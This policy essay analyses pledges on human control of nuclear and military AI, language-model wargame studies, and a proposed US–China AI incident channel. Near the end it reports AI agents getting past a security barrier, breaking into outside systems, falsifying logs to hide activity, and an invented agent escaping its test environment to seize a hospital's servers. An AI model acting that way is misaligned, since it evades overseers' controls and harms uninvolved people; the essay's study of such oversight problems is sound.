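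The hardest Russian case is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which involves no modern AI. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to send launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis, and it would check for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to surviving missiles. Russian officers have said that the system remains in service, but Russia has published very little about how it works today.

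If those accounts are right, a human still makes the final decision, so Perimeter would satisfy a pledge like the one made in Lima. But a machine would determine whether that power passes to a handful of junior officers who are cut off from everyone above them and have been told that their country is being destroyed. Removing the officers from the system would break such a pledge, even if the system used no AI.

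China's most recent formula, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, calls for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. Responsibility is different from control, since a commander can be responsible for what a machine did without having had a chance to stop it. The white paper does not describe China's warning or launch procedures. According to Su and colleagues, Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. If so, the person in control might have little time to exercise that control.

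India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul text. Including these two, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as supporting human control over nuclear use, all but Israel and North Korea.

### A warning with 30 minutes to impact

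An invented example shows how much the differences in wording matter. Suppose an American satellite detects what may be a missile due to land in 30 minutes. The timings below are made up, and real procedures would overlap more.

*Detection* takes two minutes. Software picks out a hot plume in the satellite's image and estimates where the object is going. *Assessment* takes eight minutes. Officers compare the satellite data with radar, because American practice is to seek confirmation from several independent sensors, and judge whether the attack is real. Preparing *options* takes five minutes, as staff match the attack to existing plans and brief the president. The president's *decision* takes six. *Transmission* takes five, as officers authenticate the order and send it to the missile crews, who launch with four minutes to spare.

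| Wording | Detection | Assessment | Options | Decision | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Three-power paper, 2022; Seoul, 2024; US posture review, 2022 | If critical | If critical | If critical | Assumed | If critical |
| US act, fiscal 2025 | No | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| US report, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Yes |
| British strategy, 2022 | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
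| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Under the Lima sentence, software could do all the work in 20 of the 26 minutes. It could report the launch, judge it to be an attack, recommend a response and, once the president had agreed, pass the order to the missiles. The Western formula would probably keep people in most of those steps, if "critical" means what it seems to. But human control of the decision itself is explicit in the Lima sentence and only assumed in most of the Western texts. A pledge containing both wordings would work better than one with either alone.

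Even in those six minutes, the president has less freedom than it seems, because most of the planning happens long before any crisis. Su and colleagues describe how American commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets, and how the defence secretary approves the plans. If software had drafted the plans in peacetime and then picked three of them for the president's screen, he would still control the decision in the Lima sense, but he would be choosing from options that nobody had time to question.

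### When people defer to the machine

All of these wordings require a person to be present, but none requires that person to have effective control. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of a loss of "effective" human control. Automation bias can weaken control until, as Su and colleagues describe, operators mistake the machine's suggestion for their own judgement.

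Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in every 10,000 warnings from a system is false. If the officer who checks them rejects 90% of the false ones, 1 false warning gets through for every 100,000 warnings. If the officer has come to trust the system and rejects only 20%, 1 gets through for every 12,500. False warnings then get through eight times as often, even though the system is the same and a human checks its warnings in both cases.

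Better software can make this worse. Suppose a new version cuts false warnings to 1 in 40,000, but officers trust it so much that their rejection rate falls from 90% to 20%. False warnings then get through at a rate of 1 in 50,000, twice the rate with the old software and more sceptical officers. To break even, the new version would have to produce one-eighth as many false warnings as the old one.

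The sums leave out the opposite mistake, rejecting a real warning. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar whom Su and colleagues cite, argues that people may doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency. The sums also assume that the officer has some independent reason to doubt the warning, as Petrov did in 1983. If the same software produces both the warning and the assessment meant to test it, the officer may have no such reason.

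### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Software that "informs" a decision could soon include language models, which can summarise intelligence and draft options. Several experiments have tested what such models recommend in imaginary crises. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

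In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

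The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step in the other two and the accident rule turned it into all-out war, but several of his footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of moves.

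Threats did not work very well either. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne's most useful result is probably the effect of deadlines. Nine of the games were open-ended and 12 had a stated time limit. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look reluctant to escalate. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The sample is also small. Each model's percentages seem to rest on 14 appearances, so a different result in one game would change them by about seven points.

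The 95% figure needs careful reading because it counts games rather than decisions. An average game had about 16 turns with both sides moving, which gave more than 30 chances to use nuclear weapons. If each move carried an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, about 95% of games would include it. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and may have escalated some moves to nuclear use.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from a fixed list of responses. They varied the country the model was advising, added or left out sentences about the threat to national survival, and shuffled the order of the answers. They ran every prompt five times and collected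 about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% of the time (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) and 23% (the Chinese model GLM). Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described an existential threat and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate for three of the models.

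The gap between 95% and 1.9% is largely due to what the two teams measured. Jensen's models each answered one question, while Payne's had to keep playing against an opponent until someone won. In some scenarios, Payne's models were also told as part of their roles that an opportunity might not come again. A model trying to win a game in which nobody dies has little reason to avoid nuclear weapons, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

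The results on consistency may matter more for the pledge than those on aggression. In Jensen's escalation scenarios, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of prompts. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A president's staff would probably see one answer, in one language, and might take it for a settled judgement.

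These experiments can't show how a government would behave, because nobody in them had to advise a real leader, and no leader had to accept or reject the advice. They use commercial models, which may differ a lot from anything a military would train and test for the job. Payne had no human players for comparison, so his games don't establish that people under the same rules would have been more careful. The closest comparison is a study by Lamparth and colleagues of a US–China wargame without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. High rates of nuclear use in a game also don't translate into a probability of nuclear war. The experiments do support repeatedly testing any model that drafts options under time pressure before anyone relies on it, but the Lima sentence doesn't require such testing.

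### Whether the pledge was worth making

Critics of the pledge are mostly right that it required no concessions, because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The United States had promised more in 2022 than it did in Lima, and a pledge to "maintain" human control required no change from China.

A government could still have reasons to want automatic retaliation. One that expects a first strike to kill its leaders might want a system that fires without them, and that fear produced Perimeter. A country with less than a minute to judge an incoming missile, as Pakistan apparently had in May 2025, might also be tempted. Automation could help in bargaining too. Payne cites an experimental study by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. With such a system, an enemy can't hope that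 a president will lose his nerve. The pledge therefore rules out something that a frightened state might someday want. It would matter most coming from states with small, vulnerable arsenals, such as North Korea, which has not made it.

Defenders of the pledge also say that it sets a precedent later negotiators can build on. Sullivan, in a briefing transcript held by The American Presidency Project, called it an important statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". Later events give the precedent argument some support. In the 18 months after the Lima pledge, both India and Russia made their own statements about human control over nuclear weapons, and a Trump administration with little interest in Biden's AI diplomacy kept the American commitment. But it's hard to say how much of this was due to the pledge, since the Western formula was older and these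 governments had their own reasons.

The evidence that the pledge led to anything more detailed is weak. Reuters reported at the time, in a story carried by Asia Financial, that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. Twenty months later, in July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

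Su and colleagues suggest some topics that such discussions might cover. Nuclear-armed states would identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, work out what human oversight means for each function, and support this with safety standards and testing. Two governments could agree that no leader should be told an attack is confirmed on the basis of a single AI system, or that the officer assessing a warning must be able to see the sensor data behind it. Leaving aside whether either side could verify compliance, rules like these would take up some of the 30 minutes. Generals would object to losing that time, whereas nobody had much reason to object to the sentence in Lima.

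## The US–China summits of 2026 and the understanding on military decisions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. These summits revived the official talks on AI that had lapsed after Geneva. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions generally, which would go well beyond the Lima nuclear pledge. China's published account of the meeting includes no such agreement.

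### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In May, Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that he still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. But alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model was already changing the White House's approach. People across industry and government regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare programs. Officials told the newspaper that there had been quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. On the Sunday before Trump's trip, a senior official said that the two countries should have such a channel, as they do in other sensitive areas, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

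The two sides probably worried about different things. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", because they lacked the computing power to match it. American officials worried about copying. An April memo from the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The memo said the copying also strips out security protections, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice.

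Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. The American summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments have since used this phrase to mean steady relations in general, including on trade and Taiwan, rather than the nuclear condition that arms control specialists call strategic stability.

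Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold talks on AI at Woodside two and a half years earlier, so the Beijing summit put the two governments roughly back where they had been. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' views that Stanford published after the visit, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. When Reuters reported in July that the AI talks were planned, they claimed that Washington wanted them because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed out that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and expected more American controls on Chinese AI.

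### Two texts from Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list of results the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table shows the Chinese list beside the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

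| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
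| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |

Apart from the names, these sentences are so similar that diplomats must have negotiated them as an agreed text. The American "by" and the Chinese "in" differ only slightly. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one, and a meeting in mid-November would satisfy both on any normal reading. The word "next" is odder, because it implies that an exchange had already happened. Xi likewise told Trump that the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout of the September talks. The two governments may have been counting Bessent's meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. At those meetings the Americans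 proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The dialogue's mandate is wider than the one Washington wanted in 2023, when the White House agreed to talk about the risks of advanced AI. It now also covers "benefits", which brings it closer to Beijing's preference for talks about AI in general and gives Chinese officials an opening to raise the question of who may buy AI chips. According to the September readout, Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a polite complaint about export controls.

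Neither version of the mandate mentions weapons or armed forces. The Chinese text says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but lists this outside the eight points and doesn't connect it with AI. As at Woodside, AI contacts and military contacts remained separate, and the main American negotiator on AI was the Treasury secretary.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*, Trump said of super intelligence before the summit that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's public remarks at the White House don't support that claim. He said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

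### The dispute over the name

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, he signed an order requiring the US government to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CCTV News. The US had already announced in its fact sheet that both leaders agreed to the term, but Trump himself wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry stopped short of agreeing, replying that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could keep discussing the matter.

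In Xinhua's Chinese text from Shenzhen, Xi talks about 人工智能, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. The new term, 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), appears only where Xinhua paraphrases Trump. In September, Xinhua had used the ordinary term even for Trump's remarks, so Beijing has made a small concession by reporting the American term but has not adopted it.

The Trump administration plainly means all AI when it says "SI", but the name could matter in a dispute about what the two sides promised. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which excludes the software that steers a drone into a truck. If an American promise about SI became inconvenient, the United States could cite this narrower meaning to argue that the promise didn't cover such software. A Chinese negotiator would be sensible to ask for a definition.

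### Whether the dialogue met in November

It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. According to The Korea Times, the phrase probably referred to the leaders' meeting expected in Shenzhen. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

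If the summit on 19 November was the exchange, AI shared an hour with trade, Taiwan and Iran. Xinhua's full Chinese readout names four officials who sat with Xi: Cai Qi, his chief of staff; Wang Yi, the foreign minister; He Lifeng, who runs the trade talks; and Huang Kunming, the Communist Party chief of the province that includes Shenzhen. None is a military officer or a specialist in AI. The readout mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor an exchange of testing methods. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on AI were a good thing. Asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*).

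Trade talks made more visible progress than the AI dialogue. A Board of Trade that the two governments had set up through the same series of summits held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that a working group on agriculture would follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments could have announced a date, a format and a next step for the AI dialogue just as easily, without disclosing anything sensitive. They also had not publicly clarified the incident channel's scope or how it would operate.

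### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Bessent described the understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the summit. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three quotations are from a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

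Speaking about the meeting at the White House the same day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he had earlier told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. As Frudd reports them, neither remark was about the armed forces. In his speech at the Shenzhen summit of Pacific economies, Trump had also opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Rules between two countries need not be globalist, so his statements don't necessarily conflict, but it is unclear what guardrails he meant.

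The Chinese readout contains one sentence from Xi on AI, which follows a passage on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. In the English version from Global Times (2026), he called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The full Chinese text contains no word for armed forces, weapons or military action.

The text also presents the sentence as Xi's own view. When the two sides agreed on something, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship, Xinhua reports that they agreed. That agreement also appears in the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The AI sentence has no such wording, whereas the Chinese readout from Lima attributed the nuclear pledge to both presidents. Two months earlier, in Washington, Xi had also said much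 the same thing about human control. The Chinese text does not mention any new understanding between him and Trump on military decisions in Shenzhen.

The American side has not put much in writing either. A White House social media account, Rapid Response 47, posted the clip of Bessent's first statement, which suggests he wasn't speaking only for himself. But the Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement and had received no response by publication. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

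### Three wordings, three test cases

Bessent probably meant his three sentences to be equivalent, but they would permit quite different things. Consider three invented cases:

- An operator sends a drone to search a stretch of road, and its software picks a truck and attacks it.
- A warship's computer fires 20 interceptors at incoming missiles, after an officer has switched on its automatic mode.
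- Officers order an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to disable an enemy's air-defence network. It does so, but it also cuts off the power to a nearby city.

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike | Covered, but sending the drone may count as involvement | Probably allowed, because one truck isn't major | Allowed, because people launched the wider operation |
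| Missile-defence salvo | Covered, and forbidden if each shot needs a person | Unclear whether defensive fire is a major action | Probably allowed, because the ship is only responding |
| Cyberattack | Covered, but it is unclear how many steps need a person | Forbidden if cutting the city's power counts as major | Allowed, because officers gave the order |

The first wording is either very strict or nearly empty, depending on what "involved" means. Suppose the missiles fly a kilometre per second, just above the waves, and come into radar view 30 kilometres from the ship. The crew has 30 seconds. An officer who had to approve each of the 20 interceptors separately would have a second and a half for each, even if detecting the missiles and flying the interceptors took no time. Navies have had automatic defences for decades for this reason, and neither country is likely to have given them up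 in talks that didn't reach the question of definitions. So the first wording presumably counts switching the system on as involvement. But if that's enough for the warship, it's also enough for the drone, and the wording rules out very little.

The second wording avoids this problem by covering only "major" actions, but nobody has defined "major". It might depend on the number of people killed, the weapon, the target or the risk of escalation. A drone attack on one truck is minor, but the same attack on a car carrying a head of state could start a war. The wording could also miss the combined effect of many small actions. Software could have chosen every target on the first day of the Iran war without any single strike being major.

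The third wording is the easiest to satisfy because it applies only to the moment of launch. By requiring a president to order a war, it rules out the worst case, in which software starts one by accident. It doesn't cover anything that happens after the order. In the June 2026 cyberattack, according to CCTV News, a security barrier stopped an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian health data, and the agent then found a way into a government data portal and obtained internal files. This agent was civilian, but a military agent could do the same if the officers who launch it don't choose its route.

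Even the strictest reading would not protect against bad advice from AI. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces at sea had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV News, which retold the story for Chinese viewers, an officer checked the report just before the operation and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Humans were involved at every stage, so all three of Bessent's wordings would have permitted the boarding. None of them requires the kind of source check that prevented it.

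### Does the understanding widen the Lima pledge?

Any of Bessent's versions would extend the idea behind the Lima pledge to conventional war, where armed forces are using AI. That would help to close a gap in the pledge, which does not rule out letting a machine start a large conventional attack on an enemy's missile bases. An understanding reached under Trump, following Biden's pledge, would also make it harder for a later American government to dismiss the idea as one party's project.

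It is also plausible that Xi said something of the kind. China's white paper of November 2025 had already called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, and his sentence about AI "always" remaining under human control would naturally include military AI. Chinese readouts can also omit points that a Chinese leader accepts. China's Lima readout left out the American sentence on prudent and responsible military AI, yet CCTV News reported in October 2026 that both presidents had confirmed that point. A state broadcaster's summary isn't an official text, but it suggests that the 2024 omission did not mean China had rejected the point.

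However, even if Xi accepted Bessent's wording, it is weaker than Lima's. Lima requires human *control* over a decision, while Bessent's first and third sentences require only that humans be *involved*. His first sentence even refers to decisions that SI "makes", with people taking some part in them. An officer who watches a screen and could object is involved but may not be in control. On this reading, the understanding covers much more than Lima but requires less human control.

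The stronger objection is that the understanding on military decisions is so far only one side's oral account of a meeting, not an agreement. There is no sign that negotiators prepared it as they had the Lima sentence, and Bessent's three versions differ so much that it is hard to say what Xi is supposed to have agreed to. If a Chinese drone unit let its software choose targets, American diplomats would have no Chinese text to quote.

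Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed in general terms that humans should stay in charge, and Bessent described this in military terms that Xi might or might not accept. Bessent wasn't necessarily exaggerating, because two sides can easily leave an hour-long meeting held through interpreters with different ideas of what they agreed.

The Pentagon's plans show why the definition of "major" would be contested. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd notes. The new command is compatible with Bessent's second and third wordings if drone strikes don't count as major actions. A commander who took the first wording literally would have to slow down much of the command's work. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on preserving human judgement in American weapons would bind the Pentagon,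 which an interview can't do, but Congress hasn't passed them.

### Chips and trust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. Export controls already restricted direct sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the new rules are meant to stop that. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese firms had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own.

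Bessent argued that none of this affects the military understanding, because the race for better AI is separate from the rule about human involvement. He also argued that the United States must win the race partly to defend itself against "dangerous" Chinese models. He is right that rivals can agree on safety while they compete, as the Americans and Soviets did with their hotline. But the chip controls differ from ordinary competition because Washington justifies them by pointing to China's armed forces. China therefore hears both that the two militaries should restrain their use of AI together and that its own military should have worse AI.

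A rule that keeps people in military decisions places the greatest limits on the side with faster and better software, because it can't use that advantage fully. This could affect the bargaining, since Beijing has some reason to want a strict rule while it is behind, and Washington has some reason to want few decisions to count as "major". But China would need to learn something about American military software to trust that the Americans were following such a rule, and American policy is to keep advanced AI out of Chinese hands. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed has the same difficulty, since a good test can reveal a model's weaknesses.

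In one respect, the chip dispute did less harm in 2026 than at Woodside and in Geneva. The Shenzhen readout doesn't mention chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the Straits Times that this was unsurprising, because Beijing wanted to emphasise the general direction of relations. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested separately. Leaving the protests to the ministries protects the summits, but the presidents then aren't dealing with the dispute most likely to spoil their officials' talks.

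Spying allegations added to the suspicion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to him of working for Chinese intelligence, and the company reappointed him on 23 November, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Beijing called the accusations a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe any secrets had been compromised. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the subject.

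### Before Miami

The next chance to put the understanding in writing is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The G20 is unlikely to discuss the subject because Washington has asked it not to govern AI. Any progress would therefore have to come from a separate meeting between the two presidents, who will also need to settle trade issues because their current truce expires on 10 January 2027.

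Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they enable officials to handle disputes without the presidents. The AI dialogue could start with Bessent's three sentences. Officials would have to choose one, define "major" and get the word "military" into the Chinese version.

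## How an AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would work

An incident channel is a standing line through which one government warns another of a dangerous AI event. The United States and China agreed to establish one in September 2026, after AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into outside systems that summer. Neither government has said publicly who will run the channel, what will trigger a message or what a message must contain. Each country would also have to build much of the supporting system at home before the channel could be useful.

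### What the two governments have agreed

Before the September summit, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system limited to national security threats. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said those discussions did not cover chip export controls, according to Zee News' *Trump says, ‘whoever wins AI, wins’*. The sentences that the two governments published after Xi's visit are vaguer, referring only to AI "incidents" without mentioning national security.

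The channel was also less advanced than the dialogue announced in the same texts. In the American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. More than six weeks later, on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides were setting up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said it was meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

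Trump and Xi were expected to take the idea further in Shenzhen, but there is no public sign that they did. The Straits Times report on Bessent's 20 November interview does not mention the channel. The White House had not released its own account of the meeting by then, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

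In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, listed some possible meanings of "incident": a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the channel. A central bank would be the natural recipient of a warning about a crash, but not of a report about a runaway AI agent.

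War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification, so a government that kept quiet about an incident would break no rule, at least under the terms published so far.

### From the laboratory to the other capital

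The chain begins with *detection*. A company has to notice that its agent has left the environment it was supposed to stay in, and it needs records that the agent can't alter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, so even a perfect channel to Beijing would have been no use during that week.

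The company then has to *report* the event to its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in October that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. A California law in force since January 2026 gives the largest developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report, but they mainly cover organisations that suffer an intrusion, not a company whose software causes one elsewhere.

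Military incidents may not reach the AI line. A unit that loses control of an agent will tell its commanders, but the civilians on the line may not have clearance to hear about it, and if the agent was on a secret mission, the commanders may prefer that nobody does. Each military would need standing instructions on which events to report to the civilians and how quickly. It might also want to use a different line, because the two governments agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They would then have to decide which line handles an accident involving both a company and an army, such as the loss of control of a military agent running on a commercial model.

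Someone must then decide whether the incident meets a threshold for using the channel, and the suggested thresholds differ widely. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests two other triggers, a rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and an action by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack.

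An AI agent that logs in to a Chinese web server and does no damage would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. If a self-steering American boat swerved towards a Chinese destroyer and then stopped, the destroyer's captain would want an explanation, but the incident would meet neither test.

A low reporting threshold gives earlier warning but could bury an urgent message under hundreds of trivial ones. A high threshold delays the warning because officials must first estimate the harm. The obvious compromise is to send routine notices for minor intrusions and urgent ones for real damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or something similarly critical, should quickly reach both leaders.

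Sending the message requires an office that is open at all hours, with interpreters and people who understand the technology. Triolo thinks this staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. On the American side, one candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel but would be an odd place for a technical office that works through the night. Whoever runs the office needs permission to send a first notice without approval from the top, because waking a cabinet secretary and explaining what an AI agent is would take up the first hour.

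In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists suggests the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model, provided that the two countries avoid the original's limitations. Washington and Moscow agreed to set them up in 1987 and still run them around the clock. They have mostly carried routine notices, such as advance word of missile tests. This routine traffic is valuable because the staff have handled thousands of ordinary messages before an alarming one arrives.

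The last step is to *verify and answer*. The receiving office has to compare the message with the victim's computer records, so it needs a quick way to get them from a hospital, a power company or a military command. It also needs authority to reply. Both sides will hold back details that reveal how their systems work or how they detect intrusions. Triolo thinks that an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

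### A hospital in Wuhan

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or worsen a conflict. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The following case is invented but builds on Chan's example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

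Suppose an AI agent that an American company is training escapes its test environment to get more computing power and takes over servers at a hospital in Wuhan. The hospital loses access to patient records, its laboratory can't send results to the wards, and it turns ambulances away. Its technicians find stolen passwords, traffic from rented servers in Singapore and gaps in the logs.

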